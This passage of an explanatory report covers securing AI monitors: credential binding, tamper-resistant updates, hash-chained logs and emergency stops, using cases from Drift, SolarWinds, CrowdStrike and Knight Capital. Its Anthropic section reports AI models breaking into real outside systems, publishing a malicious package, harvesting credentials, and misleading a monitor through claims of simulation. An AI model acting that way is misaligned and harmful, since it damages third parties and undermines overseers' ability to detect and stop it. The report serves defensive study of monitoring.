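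Neither stronger passwords nor a second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, would have helped. Those checks apply when a person logs in, and here a person had already approved Drift. The FBI alert *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) makes this point about a related campaign, in which callers tricked employees into approving a malicious program. Salesforce had issued the program's tokens, so the program's activity could look like that of a trusted connection.

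Bearer tokens are popular because a program only has to store the token and send it. Okta's security chief, David Bradbury, complained to CyberScoop that online services do "what's easy and what works". He argued that a token that works only for the program it was issued to could have prevented the central problem in the Drift thefts.

### Tying a token to a private key

The method Bradbury had in mind is Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP). Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023) set it out in the internet standard RFC 9449, *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*. It uses two linked keys. A program signs messages with a private key, which it keeps secret, and the public key lets anyone check the signatures but not produce them.

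Suppose the invoice agent's monitor needs to read the accounting system. With DPoP, it would work like this:

1. The monitor's software creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one.
2. It asks the server that issues tokens for access. With the request it sends a proof, which is a short signed message that includes the public key.
3. The server checks the signature and issues a token tied to a fingerprint of that public key. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the key, and in practice no other key will produce the same one.
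4. For each request to the accounting system, the monitor signs a new proof. It states what kind of request this is, the address it is going to, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token.
5. The accounting system checks the token as before. It then checks that the signature is valid, that the public key matches the fingerprint tied to the token, and that the details in the proof match the request.

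A thief who has copied only the token can try three things:

| What the thief sends | What the accounting system finds |
|---|---|
| The token alone | The proof is missing, so it refuses the request |
| The token with a proof signed by the thief's own key | The signature is valid, but the key does not match the one tied to the token |
| The token with an old proof copied from the monitor | The time is too old, or the address or type of request is wrong |

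The last attempt can succeed if the thief is quick and repeats the same request. To prevent this, the accounting system can store the unique numbers it has already received and reject repeats. It can also give the monitor an unpredictable value to include in its next proof, so that a proof made earlier won't work.

Mutual TLS is another way to tie a token to a program. Both sides of a connection prove their identity with certificates, and the service accepts the token only over a connection that uses the right certificate. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) recommends either DPoP or mutual TLS. It was published after intruders stole tokens from Gainsight, another company whose software connects to Salesforce, and gained access to the tokens of more than 200 organisations. Okta sells software that supports DPoP, so it benefits if others adopt the method, but its explanation of how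 a copied token fails is sound.

DPoP is less certain to have stopped the Drift thefts than Bradbury suggests. The intruders were inside the systems where Drift kept its customers' tokens. If Drift had stored its private keys in the same place, the intruders could have copied both and signed valid proofs on their own machines. Salesloft has not published enough about how the intruders took the tokens to settle the question. DPoP protects a token that leaks without its private key, for instance through a log. It protects against a break-in like this one only if the keys are harder to copy than the tokens.

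### Keys in hardware and short-lived identities

One way to do that is to keep the key in a security chip. The chip signs whatever the software passes to it but never releases the key, so an intruder who copies every file on the machine still doesn't get the key. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, April 2026), a survey of the field, describes a further use of such hardware. The hardware can record which software a machine started with, or run a program in a sealed part of the processor, and then produce a signed report of what is running, called an attestation. A company could require a valid attestation before it gives a monitor any credentials. A thief who had altered the monitor's program would then get no credentials, as long as the alteration changed something the report measures.

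Another approach is to stop storing long-lived secrets. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a standard for giving each running program, or workload, its own identity. When the monitor starts, it requests an identity from a helper program that runs on every machine, without presenting a password. The helper checks facts about the program making the request, such as which user account it runs under and the fingerprint of the software package it came from. If these match what an administrator has registered, the monitor receives a short-lived signed certificate, which the helper renews for as long as the monitor runs. Another program on the same machine can't get the monitor's certificate just by requesting it.

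This would have removed some of what the Drift intruders found on their way in, because code and settings no longer need to contain passwords for a company's own systems. It would not have replaced the tokens for Salesforce, which Salesforce issues under its own rules. Otsuka and colleagues also note that SPIFFE establishes which program is connecting but not what it may do. The company still has to write those permissions, and a monitor with too much access remains a good target even if its identity is perfectly verified.

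### A 90-day token and a 10-minute token

Suppose one company replaces its monitors' bearer tokens every 90 days and another replaces them every 10 minutes. A thief copies a token from each company, and each theft is equally likely to happen at any point in the token's life.

| | 90-day token | 10-minute token |
|---|---|---|
| Longest time it can stay useful | 90 days | 10 minutes |
| Average time left when the thief copies it | 45 days | 5 minutes |
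| Longest useful time if the company cancels it after 12 days | 12 days | 10 minutes |

Drift's tokens were cancelled twelve days after the first thefts from Salesforce. With the 10-minute token, the company depends much less on noticing the theft, because the token would have expired long before anyone raised an alarm.

Cloudflare's timeline shows the benefit and the limit of short token lifetimes. The intruder logged in on 12 August and took the support cases four and a half days later. A 10-minute token would have expired before the intruder had studied the system. But the export took just over three minutes, so a thief who already knew what to copy could have finished with one fresh token.

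After the breach, Cloudflare decided to replace the secrets for its outside connections every week. This is much better than leaving them in place for months, but a weekly replacement at a random time would have had only about a 65% chance of falling between the intruder's first login and the export.

A short token lifetime also fails if the thief can get new tokens. OAuth programs often hold a second credential, a refresh token, which they exchange for a new access token when the old one expires. Salesloft had to cancel both kinds. If a thief copies a refresh token that works for 90 days, the 10-minute limit on the access token makes little difference. The program that renews the monitor's tokens therefore needs at least as much protection as the tokens themselves, through either a bound key or the kind of check SPIFFE makes.

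### Telling other services about a theft

When a company discovers a theft, every service that accepts the stolen credential needs to be alerted. The Continuous Access Evaluation Protocol (CAEP), from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, provides a common format for these alerts. A service that detects a problem sends subscribed services a signed message, such as a notice that a session has ended or a credential has changed. Each recipient can then cut off access without waiting for the token to expire.

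In the Drift case, such signals might have helped with the email tokens. Salesloft cancelled the connections to Salesforce on 20 August, but Google did not confirm the theft of email tokens until 28 August. A warning on 20 August that covered all of Drift's connections would have given Google a reason to suspend them eight days earlier. It would not have recovered the stolen data. The known use of the email tokens was on 9 August, and Cloudflare's support cases had also been stolen before the 20th.

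CAEP speeds up the response after a breach is discovered, but most of the delay in August came before that. A monitor is well placed to shorten this delay because it can trigger a warning when it detects an agent's token being used from an unfamiliar address. The services receiving the warning must check that it is genuine, because a forged one could cut off a working monitor, just as a false stop command could halt working agents.

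### When the intruder controls the machine

All these protections make credentials harder to use elsewhere, but they don't stop an intruder who controls the monitor's own machine from using them there. The intruder can have the security chip sign requests, because the chip can't distinguish them from the monitor's. Each request then has a valid signature from the right key and comes from an approved address. A short token lifetime doesn't help either, since the machine keeps renewing the token. The intruder may even sign proofs dated in the future and take them away to use later, unless the service requires each proof to include an unpredictable value, as DPoP allows.

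A theft in June 2026 came close to this situation. Klue sells market research software that connects to its customers' sales systems, including Salesforce. Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026) reports that intruders got in on 11 June with a credential from an abandoned prototype. They then installed a code update on Klue's servers that collected customers' OAuth tokens as the software used them. The credential dated from a 2022 trial, according to Help Net Security's *LastPass customer data exposed through Klue supply chain attack* (2026). The companies that reported being affected included LastPass, which makes a password manager, and several security vendors.

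If Klue's tokens had been tied to keys in hardware, the intruders could not have used them from their own machines. But their code was already running on Klue's servers and could have requested customers' data from there. That would have been harder to hide and easier to stop, because removing the code would have ended the access. Key-bound tokens therefore help even against an intruder on the machine, though they only limit the theft to the duration of the break-in and do not prevent it.

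An intruder may not need to control the machine to take over an AI agent. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a prompt injection can do this without affecting the agent's credentials, so the agent still passes every identity check. A monitor can be taken over in the same way, so confirming that a verdict came from the real monitor doesn't show that the verdict is right.

### Standards for agent identity

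The techniques for protecting a program's credentials are more mature than the standards written specially for AI agents. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards, drafts and other documents and found that none covered an agent's identity from its creation to its retirement. The main pieces stood as follows:

| Standard or project | Status in April 2026 | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
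| DPoP | Published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) in 2023 | Ties a token to a key |
| SPIFFE | Companies already use it | Gives each running program a short-lived identity |
| CAEP | Published by the OpenID Foundation | Passes on warnings about credentials |
| AIMS | A draft that individuals submitted to an IETF working group | Combines existing standards into a scheme for agents |
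| On-behalf-of tokens for agents | OpenID Foundation proposal | Name both the user and the agent acting for that user |
| Paper on agent identity by the US standards institute, NIST | Concept paper, February 2026 | Lists areas to work on, without instructions for building anything |

The published standards are voluntary. A company can adopt them now, but only if the services it connects to accept them, and no law in the survey requires those services to do so. DPoP is formally a "Proposed Standard", the normal status for internet standards in use.

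The AIMS draft is the most ambitious attempt to combine these pieces for agents. It starts from SPIFFE identities and adds signed proofs much like DPoP's, along with a link from each agent to the person or organisation that owns it. Its security considerations section still read "TODO Security" when the survey appeared, so a company could use the draft as a rough design but not yet rely on it.

The OpenID proposal addresses a different weakness. Many agents reuse their user's token, so nobody can tell from a log whether the person or the agent acted. An on-behalf-of token names the user and the agent separately. This works for one handover, from a user to an agent. If the task then passes through a second and third agent, no standard ready for everyday use lets the last service verify the whole chain. A monitor would have the same difficulty establishing who had authorised a payment that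 several agents had handled.

Other official work is at an early stage. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. Singapore's cybersecurity agency issued more specific guidance in October 2025 that called for a register of trusted agents and short-lived tokens. The OpenID Foundation is developing IPSIE, a common set of security features for business software that includes shared warnings and a standard way to cancel tokens. Okta helped start that project and has urged software buyers to demand these features.

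Organisations are well behind even the published standards. Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Gravitee, a software company, in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared keys and only 21.9% gave agents their own identities. If a monitor shares a key with the agents it watches, the logs can't show which of them made a request, and cancelling the key after a theft cuts off the monitor too.

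None of these standards and projects is designed specifically for monitors. Otsuka and colleagues sort non-human identities into models, agents, running programs and delegated permissions, with no separate category for a program that supervises the others. A monitor can use DPoP or SPIFFE like any other program, and a company can give it one credential for reading logs and another for stopping agents, so a thief who copies the first can't use it to stop agents. But the company has to decide which agents a monitor may stop, and who may issue or cancel the monitor's credentials. If the monitored agents can reach the system that issues those credentials, they may be able to obtain a valid identity for a false monitor without stealing the real monitor's credentials.

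## Altered monitors and incomplete records: SolarWinds, CrowdStrike and Anthropic's missed incident

An attacker does not need a monitor's credentials if they can change the monitor itself. The usual defence is immutability, which strictly means that nobody can change the monitor's program, settings or records once they are in place, but is also used loosely to mean that only a separate, authorised procedure can change them. SolarWinds, which makes network-monitoring software, had such a procedure, and in 2020 intruders used it to send an altered program to thousands of customers. In July 2024, an update that the security company CrowdStrike released through its own procedure crashed about 8.5 million computers.

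### The altered update at SolarWinds

Companies and government agencies use SolarWinds' product Orion to monitor their networks and manage the devices connected to them. The intruders got into SolarWinds' build environment rather than attacking these customers directly. The build environment is the set of machines that turn the developers' source code into the finished program.

Krebs on Security (2021) describes a trial run in October 2019, when SolarWinds unknowingly sent customers an update containing the intruders' test code. By February 2020, the intruders had used a tool called Sunspot to add a backdoor (a hidden way into a system) to SolarWinds' Orion software. SolarWinds then signed the altered program and sent it out as an ordinary update. CrowdStrike, which helped investigate the attack, explains in *SUNSPOT* that the tool worked without alerting the developers.

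In December 2020, SolarWinds wrote to about 33,000 Orion customers. It believed that fewer than 18,000 of them had installed the altered version, according to a regulatory filing quoted in Paganini's *SolarWinds confirms 18,000 customers may have been impacted* (2020). The company later estimated that the intruders had activated the backdoor in that version at fewer than 100 customers, according to The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack*. The attack compromised nine US federal agencies, according to Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents*.

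The backdoor stayed hidden for at least nine months. FireEye, a security company, detected an intrusion into its own systems in November 2020 and later told SolarWinds about the compromise, according to GAO, the US government's audit office. Customers who relied on Orion to spot intruders were using a tool the intruders had already altered.

### What a signature proves

A software signature works like the signed proofs that protect a token. The vendor signs a fingerprint of the finished file with its private key. The customer's computer calculates the fingerprint of the file it received and checks that it matches the signed one. If even one character has changed since the signing, the check fails.

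A valid signature proves only that someone with access to the private key signed this exact file, not that the file matches the source code the developers wrote, that anyone tested it, or that it is safe. The intruders at SolarWinds inserted their backdoor before the company signed the file, so the signature was valid for the version that contained it. If a customer had removed the backdoor, the repaired file would have failed the signature check.

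A vendor can reduce this risk by building the program twice, on separate machines run by separate teams, and signing it only if the two fingerprints match. This would probably have exposed the Orion backdoor if the intruders had controlled only one of the build systems. The build process must always produce the same file from the same source, which takes some work because build tools often insert details such as the time. The comparison fails to detect harmful code that is in the source both teams use.

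Checking an AI model this way is harder because training a large model twice on the same data rarely produces exactly the same weights, the learned values that determine its answers. A company that buys a monitoring model can verify that it received the weights the vendor signed, but has no comparable way to check whether anyone interfered with the training.

### The faulty update at CrowdStrike

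CrowdStrike's security monitor, Falcon, runs a sensor on each customer's machine. Part of the Windows sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that this lets the sensor see programs start and files change, and block malicious programs. The sensor loads early in start-up so that it can catch malware that starts before ordinary programs do. These are good reasons to run in the kernel, but a fault there can crash the whole machine, whereas a fault in an ordinary program usually crashes only that program.

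The company updated Falcon in two ways. It released new versions of the sensor in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent small files of detection rules, which let the sensors recognise new attack techniques without a new version of the sensor. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) emphasises that these files contain configuration data and no code. The company did not put these files through the same staged release, and customers had less control over them.

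The failure began with a mismatch between two numbers:

1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike introduced a type of rule that could examine 21 pieces of information about an event. The sensor's code supplied only 20.
2. The tests missed this because every test rule accepted any value for the 21st item, so the sensor never tried to read it. The first rules that CrowdStrike sent to customers did the same and worked normally.
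3. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a particular value for the 21st item. A program called the Content Validator checked the rule first, but it also assumed that the sensor would supply 21 items, and passed it.
4. The sensors tried to read the 21st item, went past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many of them ran critical services, and GAO's *Cyber Resiliency* (2024) notes that the outage grounded flights and interrupted hospital care.

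Withdrawing the file did not repair the machines that had already crashed. Many were stuck in a loop of crashing and restarting (Foley, 2024, *Four lessons Microsoft customers can learn from the CrowdStrike meltdown*). For virtual servers, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CrowdStrike System Outage* advised administrators to detach the server's disk, attach it to a new server, delete the faulty file, then move the disk back. By 29 July, ten days after the crash, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before the update.

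A signature would not have prevented the outage, because the file really did come from CrowdStrike. Certification did not prevent it either, because CrowdStrike puts each new Windows version of the sensor through Microsoft's certification tests only with the rule files current at the time. The July file changed what the certified program did without changing the program. New instructions can likewise change what an AI monitor does without changing the underlying model.

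### Staged updates and a way back

CrowdStrike now sends each new rule file to a small group of machines first. It collects data on how they are running, then sends the file to a larger group or rolls it back. Customers can choose when and where they receive the files. If CrowdStrike had stopped after a first group containing 1% of the machines that crashed, about 85,000 machines would have gone down instead of 8.5 million.

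An AI monitor can fail without crashing. If new instructions make it miss half the attacks it used to catch, staff may notice only the drop in alarms, and welcome it. At each stage of a rollout, the company therefore needs to run the old and new versions on test attacks with known answers and compare the results.

The company also needs a way to restore a working version of the monitor when the current one fails. For example, the machine could keep the previous version and a small, separate program that restores it after several failed starts. But an attacker could then crash the monitor on purpose to bring back a version with a known weakness. The company can prevent that by setting a minimum version, as long as the oldest permitted version is sound.

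A monitor that nobody can change could not be updated in stages or rolled back, and any flaw that an agent discovered would remain. CrowdStrike's customers can pause rule updates, but CIS's *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage* warns that a paused sensor becomes less effective over time. But any procedure for updating a monitor could also deliver an attacker's version, as happened at SolarWinds.

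The loose meaning of immutability is therefore the practical one for the monitor's program and settings. The agents it watches must have no way to change them, and an ordinary administrator shouldn't be able to change them alone. An update could require approval from two people, a comparison of two separate builds, and a staged release. These precautions take time, and CrowdStrike created its rule files to respond quickly to new threats. While a new rule is being tested on the first group of machines, the others don't have it. A company under attack will want to skip the stages, so it should decide beforehand who may do so.

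### Measured boot and remote attestation

An attestation, the signed report of what a machine is running, is useful only if an altered monitor can't fake it. Measured boot uses a security chip to record each program as the machine starts (steps 1 to 3). Remote attestation then lets another computer check the record (steps 4 to 6):

1. When the machine is switched on, a small program built into it runs first. It calculates the fingerprint of the next program in the start-up sequence and gives it to the security chip before letting that program run.
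2. The chip combines this fingerprint with a running value that it already holds and calculates a new running value from the two. Software cannot set the running value directly, and only a restart clears it.
3. Each program does the same for the one after it, through the operating system to the monitor's program and settings.
4. The company's checking server sends the machine an unpredictable number.
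5. The chip signs that number and its running value.
6. The server checks the signature and the number, then compares the running value with the one that the approved version should produce. If they match, it issues the monitor's credentials.

An altered monitor cannot erase the evidence of the change, because the previous program recorded the monitor's fingerprint before the monitor started. It also cannot pass off an old report as new, because the old report would contain the wrong number.

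Measured boot doesn't stop altered software from running, so by itself it is only tamper-evident. Even when the server withholds the credentials, the check is only as reliable as its list of approved values. If Orion's customers had taken their approved value from SolarWinds' signed release, the altered version would have matched it.

The measurement also covers only the machine's state at startup. It can miss an intruder who later changes the program in memory, and it would miss a rule file like CrowdStrike's that arrives while the sensor is running, unless the system measures new files too. During a staged update, the server has to accept both the old and new values, and someone has to remove the old one afterwards.

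### What has to stay fixed in an AI monitor

For an ordinary program, the main things to protect are the program file and its settings. An AI monitor has more parts that can change its verdict. These are the ones that the monitor of an invoice agent would need to protect:

| Part | What a harmful change could do | What makes it hard to fix in place |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Make the model pass any payment to one particular account | An outside provider may run the model and replace it without the company being able to check |
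| Instructions | Exempt a supplier from checks with one extra sentence | Staff need to revise them as methods of fraud change |
| Thresholds | Silence most alarms by raising the score that triggers one | Each new model needs its own thresholds |
| Tools | Make a supplier lookup use a false list | The list behind a tool can change while the tool's program stays the same |
| Memory | Clear later payments with a false note that someone confirmed an account by phone | The monitor has to write to its memory as it works |

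The weights, instructions, thresholds and tools affect one another, so it makes sense to test and sign them as a single release. Changing a threshold then requires a new release and another round of tests. When an outside provider runs the model, a security chip on the company's own machine can measure only the software that contacts the provider. For the model itself, the company would have to rely on the provider's word or an attestation from the provider's machines.

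Memory needs a different approach. Starting each case with an empty memory would prevent a false note from affecting the next case, but the monitor could not then recognise an attack spread over several invoices. Another option is to let it add notes, each with a source and an expiry date, but not edit old ones.

### A monitor persuaded by what it reads

Even if a company fixes all these parts, text written by the monitored agents can still sway the monitor's judgement. Anthropic measured this effect after some of its models attacked real organisations during cybersecurity tests.

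The tests required Claude models to break into the systems of fictional companies and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its chain of thought, the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation.

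Anthropic later ran the transcript through an offline monitor, a prompted Claude Opus 4.8 with a second stage to filter its flags. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Mythos 5's claim that everything was simulated had led the monitor to treat the activity as allowed. Anthropic found no attempt by Mythos 5 to evade oversight, so it apparently misled the monitor by accident. A model trying to mislead a monitor might do so more effectively.

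Hiding the reasoning from the monitor would not solve the problem in general. In another of the incidents, an internal research model attacked outside systems, then stopped after identifying its target as real. The monitor flagged this case only because the model's reasoning described the harm, not because of anything in the actions or results. A company could run its monitor both with and without the reasoning and act on a flag from either, but this would roughly double the computation and probably produce more false alarms.

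Another experiment shows how strongly context can affect a model whose weights stay the same. Anthropic showed the results that Mythos 5 had received during the incident, one at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such signs in only three cases, about 1%.

Instructions can also lose their influence without being altered. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came after the reminder. These experiments tested the agent, not a monitor, but a monitor that reads long transcripts may have similar weaknesses.

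People can be swayed by a transcript too. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Anthropic accepted that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

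The company can settle factual questions without relying on the transcript. A simple network test would have shown whether the machine could reach the internet, whatever the model had written about simulations. Many questions about an agent's conduct, such as whether an unusual payment is justified, have no such test. For those, the company can at least show the monitor evidence that the agent did not write, such as the supplier's records.

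Examining hostile material can also put the monitor at risk. Anthropic believes all 15 systems that installed the PyPI package belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in closed environments to check for malware. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials to the package, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the vendor's live database.

### Hash-chained logs

When a monitor misses something, investigators need the original records, which is a problem if agents can edit them. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. It uses a hash function, H, the kind of calculation that produces a fingerprint. Each log entry, e_i, gets a code, h_i, that the system calculates from the entry and the previous code:

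h_i = H(h_(i-1), e_i)

Suppose the invoice agent makes three payments, of €120, €950 and €80, and an intruder wants the log to show €450 instead of €950. To keep the numbers small, let H multiply the previous code by 31, add the amount, divide by 997 and keep the remainder. The chain starts from an agreed code of 10, so the first code is 31 × 10 + 120 = 430. The second code is 322, the remainder when 31 × 430 + 950 = 14,280 is divided by 997.

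| Entry | True amount | True code | Amount after the change | Code that fits the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €120 | 430 | €120 | 430 |
| 2 | €950 | 322 | €450 | 819 |
| 3 | €80 | 92 | €80 | 544 |

The intruder can try three things:

- If the intruder changes only the amount, an auditor who recalculates the second code gets 819, but the log still shows 322.
- If the intruder also changes the second code to 819, the auditor gets 544 for the third entry, but the log still shows 92.
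- If the intruder changes both codes, every entry fits the one before it, and the log passes the check.

The auditor can detect the last change only with a copy of the final code, 92, kept where the intruder could not reach it. The company should therefore regularly send the latest code to a separate system that neither the agents nor the monitor can alter. If it sends one every hour, an intruder can rewrite at most the last hour of the log without being caught. The auditor can also use the outside copy to detect deletions from the end of the log, which leave a shorter but valid chain.

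The code 92 proves that something changed, but nobody can work out from it that the missing amount was €950. To recover the true record, the company also has to keep copies of the entries outside the system.

The small function in this example is easy to fool, because adding €997 to a payment doesn't change its code. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody has found two inputs with the same code. The security chip's running value in measured boot is also a hash chain, and its entries are the programs' fingerprints.

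A hash chain protects an entry only after the system has written it. If an agent writes its own log, it can write a false entry, and the chain will preserve it. The enforcement point should write the log instead, because it handles the actual request.

### The incident that Anthropic's review missed

Anthropic began reviewing its old cybersecurity tests on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own role in the Hugging Face attack. It examined 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. By 24 July, it had found three incidents across six runs, which it published on 30 July. The two affected organisations it had managed to contact by then had not noticed the intrusions.

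A fourth incident had occurred in January. To save time, Anthropic had used AI agents for the search, which missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. The company found them in August while collecting material for an outside investigation by METR. It disclosed the incident on 9 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

In the January test, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, so it could no longer complete the task. It tried to end the test, but the command failed because of a fault in the harness. It tried to give up seven more times. Between these attempts, it found a way onto the internet and got into an outside party's machine, where it found a password in a file. It used the password to gain administrator access, collected more credentials and read one person's private information. The run ended when the model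 used up its token budget.

Anthropic does not say exactly how the missed transcripts relate to the 141,006 it reviewed, but its wording suggests they were not among them. If so, the search failed because it did not include the right transcripts. Nothing suggests that anyone had altered the January transcript, so a hash-chain check in July would have found every entry intact, and the review would still have missed the incident.

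This is why an audit "is only as credible as its coverage", as Raftari (2026) writes in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*. Raftari argues that a clean result means little unless the organisation can show that it had all the transcripts, the logs were intact, its search could find what it was looking for, and someone independent had checked. Of these, a hash chain helps to show only that the logs were intact.

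To check that a review is complete, a company needs to compare the transcripts with a list from another source. The system that launches test runs could number them so that reviewers could look for missing numbers. Network equipment could list every machine that contacted an outside address, and reviewers could look for the matching transcripts. Anthropic acknowledged in July that it and its testing partner could have reviewed the network logs more thoroughly, and that real-time monitoring of the test logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Reviewers could test the search itself by adding a few artificial incidents to the transcripts and counting how many it finds.

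Outsiders need to know what a review covered before they can judge its result. In a letter, US Representative Casar's office complained that Anthropic had not fully answered which period, models and types of test the 141,006 runs covered, or whether the three incidents were the only ones. Even Anthropic's later search of 481 million transcripts could find an incident only if the company had included its transcript and the transcript contained signs of internet access, such as web addresses.

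## Stopping automated systems: Knight Capital and stand-down drills for AI agents

Intact records and a reliable monitor prevent harm only if something stops the system in time. Stockbrokers faced this problem before AI agents existed, because they let software trade faster than anyone could follow. In 2012, the broker Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August that year, a fault in its trading software cost it more than $460 million. Senior staff noticed something odd when the market opened, but the software kept sending orders for 45 minutes.

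The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case against the firm by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

### How Knight lost $460 million

Knight's router, a program called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones for the exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, relied on a counter to stop it once a customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

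In July 2012, Knight installed new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the yes-or-no setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. Knight had installed the code in stages, as CrowdStrike now does with its rule files. Staging limits the damage from a faulty new version, but someone must still check that every machine has received it.

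When the market opened, the eighth server read the setting in the old way and started Power Peg. Without a working counter, the function kept sending orders for trades already complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that they were complete but did not pass this on to the router. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. These left Knight holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had also sold about $3.15 billion of other shares by mistake.

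The averages show how little time there was:

- The loss was $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $10.2 million a minute.
- The unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion, so they grew by about $148 million a minute.

Many of these positions collected in a holding account with a $2 million limit. At their average rate, the unwanted trades would have exceeded that limit in less than a second.

### The warnings at Knight

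From about 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, a Knight system sent staff 97 automatic emails that named the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. (OpenAI's staff did read their alert on 27 June 2026, but let the run continue.)

Knight's main tool for monitoring risk showed positions only after trades had happened. It raised no alarms and did not show the limits, so the person watching had to know them already. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its reports inaccurate. Senior staff could see positions piling up in the holding account, but the account mixed trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from.

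Nothing connected the account's limit to the router. Knight checked orders before they reached the router, but it had no adequate check on the orders the router sent out. The SEC suggested comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, which requires simple counting and no AI.

Staff could not have reacted within a second, but they could still have prevented most of the loss. At the average rate of loss, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have limited the total to about $51 million. Knight had no procedure that told its technicians when to disconnect a faulty system, so they tried to repair the router while it was trading. During the repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too.

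Knight had already received a different kind of warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote prices. It fixed that system but did not ask whether other systems could also send erroneous orders.

### The market access rule

Knight had broken the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010. The SEC (2013) announced that the firm would pay $12 million in the first case brought under the rule.

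The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that reject any order that would take the broker or a customer over a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders that are too large, priced outside a reasonable range, or apparently duplicates. Brokers must review the controls at least once a year, and their chief executive must certify them.

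According to the SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), a broker can rely on manual checks only for an order that people handle entirely by hand. If any electronic system helps carry out the trade, the checks before it must be automatic. People still choose the limits those checks enforce and must be able to justify them.

The rule also requires these controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". Under the guidance, the broker must be able to monitor the controls directly, and nobody else may adjust them during the day, so a customer cannot raise its own credit limit. A broker can buy the software from another firm, but that firm must be independent of the customer, and the broker must understand how the controls work.

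The rule does not cover AI monitors in general, but its wording is a useful standard for them. A company that met this standard could change its invoice agent's payment limit immediately, and neither the agent nor any supplier could change it. Many monitors would fall short, because their vendors can send new detection rules or replace the underlying model without the customer's approval. A monitor built into the agent's own product, such as those in Claude Code and Codex, might also not be independent, since the same company supplies the agent and the monitor. The fixed program that holds the bank token is the easiest part for a company to control exclusively.

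Brokers have struggled with the same dependence on vendors. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees US brokers, describes firms that used vendors' controls without understanding how those controls worked, and firms that let a trading venue set their financial limits.

### The timing test

An alarm prevents harm only if the whole response is faster than the harm:

time to raise the alert + time to decide + time to stop < shortest time to harm

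Raftari proposes measuring these times under a realistic workload, with several agents running at once. The average time to harm is the wrong figure to use because the fastest attacks cause harm sooner.

Suppose the invoice agent's payments leave the bank 20 seconds after the agent submits them. A monitor takes 9.5 seconds to assess a payment, roughly the time the Sentinel prototype took with Gemma 4, and cancelling the payment takes another 5 seconds.

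| Arrangement | Response time | Time to harm | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk decides within 10 minutes | About 10 minutes 15 seconds | 20 seconds | No |
| The monitor cancels the payment itself | 14.5 seconds | 20 seconds | Yes |
| A clerk decides, but the bank sends payments once a day, five hours later | About 10 minutes 15 seconds | 5 hours | Yes |

The second arrangement has a margin of only 5.5 seconds. If ten payments arrive together and the monitor assesses them one at a time, the last verdict comes after 95 seconds. Knight's monitoring tool slowed down in the same way, so a test under light traffic can give the wrong result.

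The company can avoid the race by holding each payment at the enforcement point until the monitor has checked it. Raftari recommends this for any action with serious consequences. The timing test then matters mainly for harm that builds up over many permitted actions, as it did in Knight's trading.

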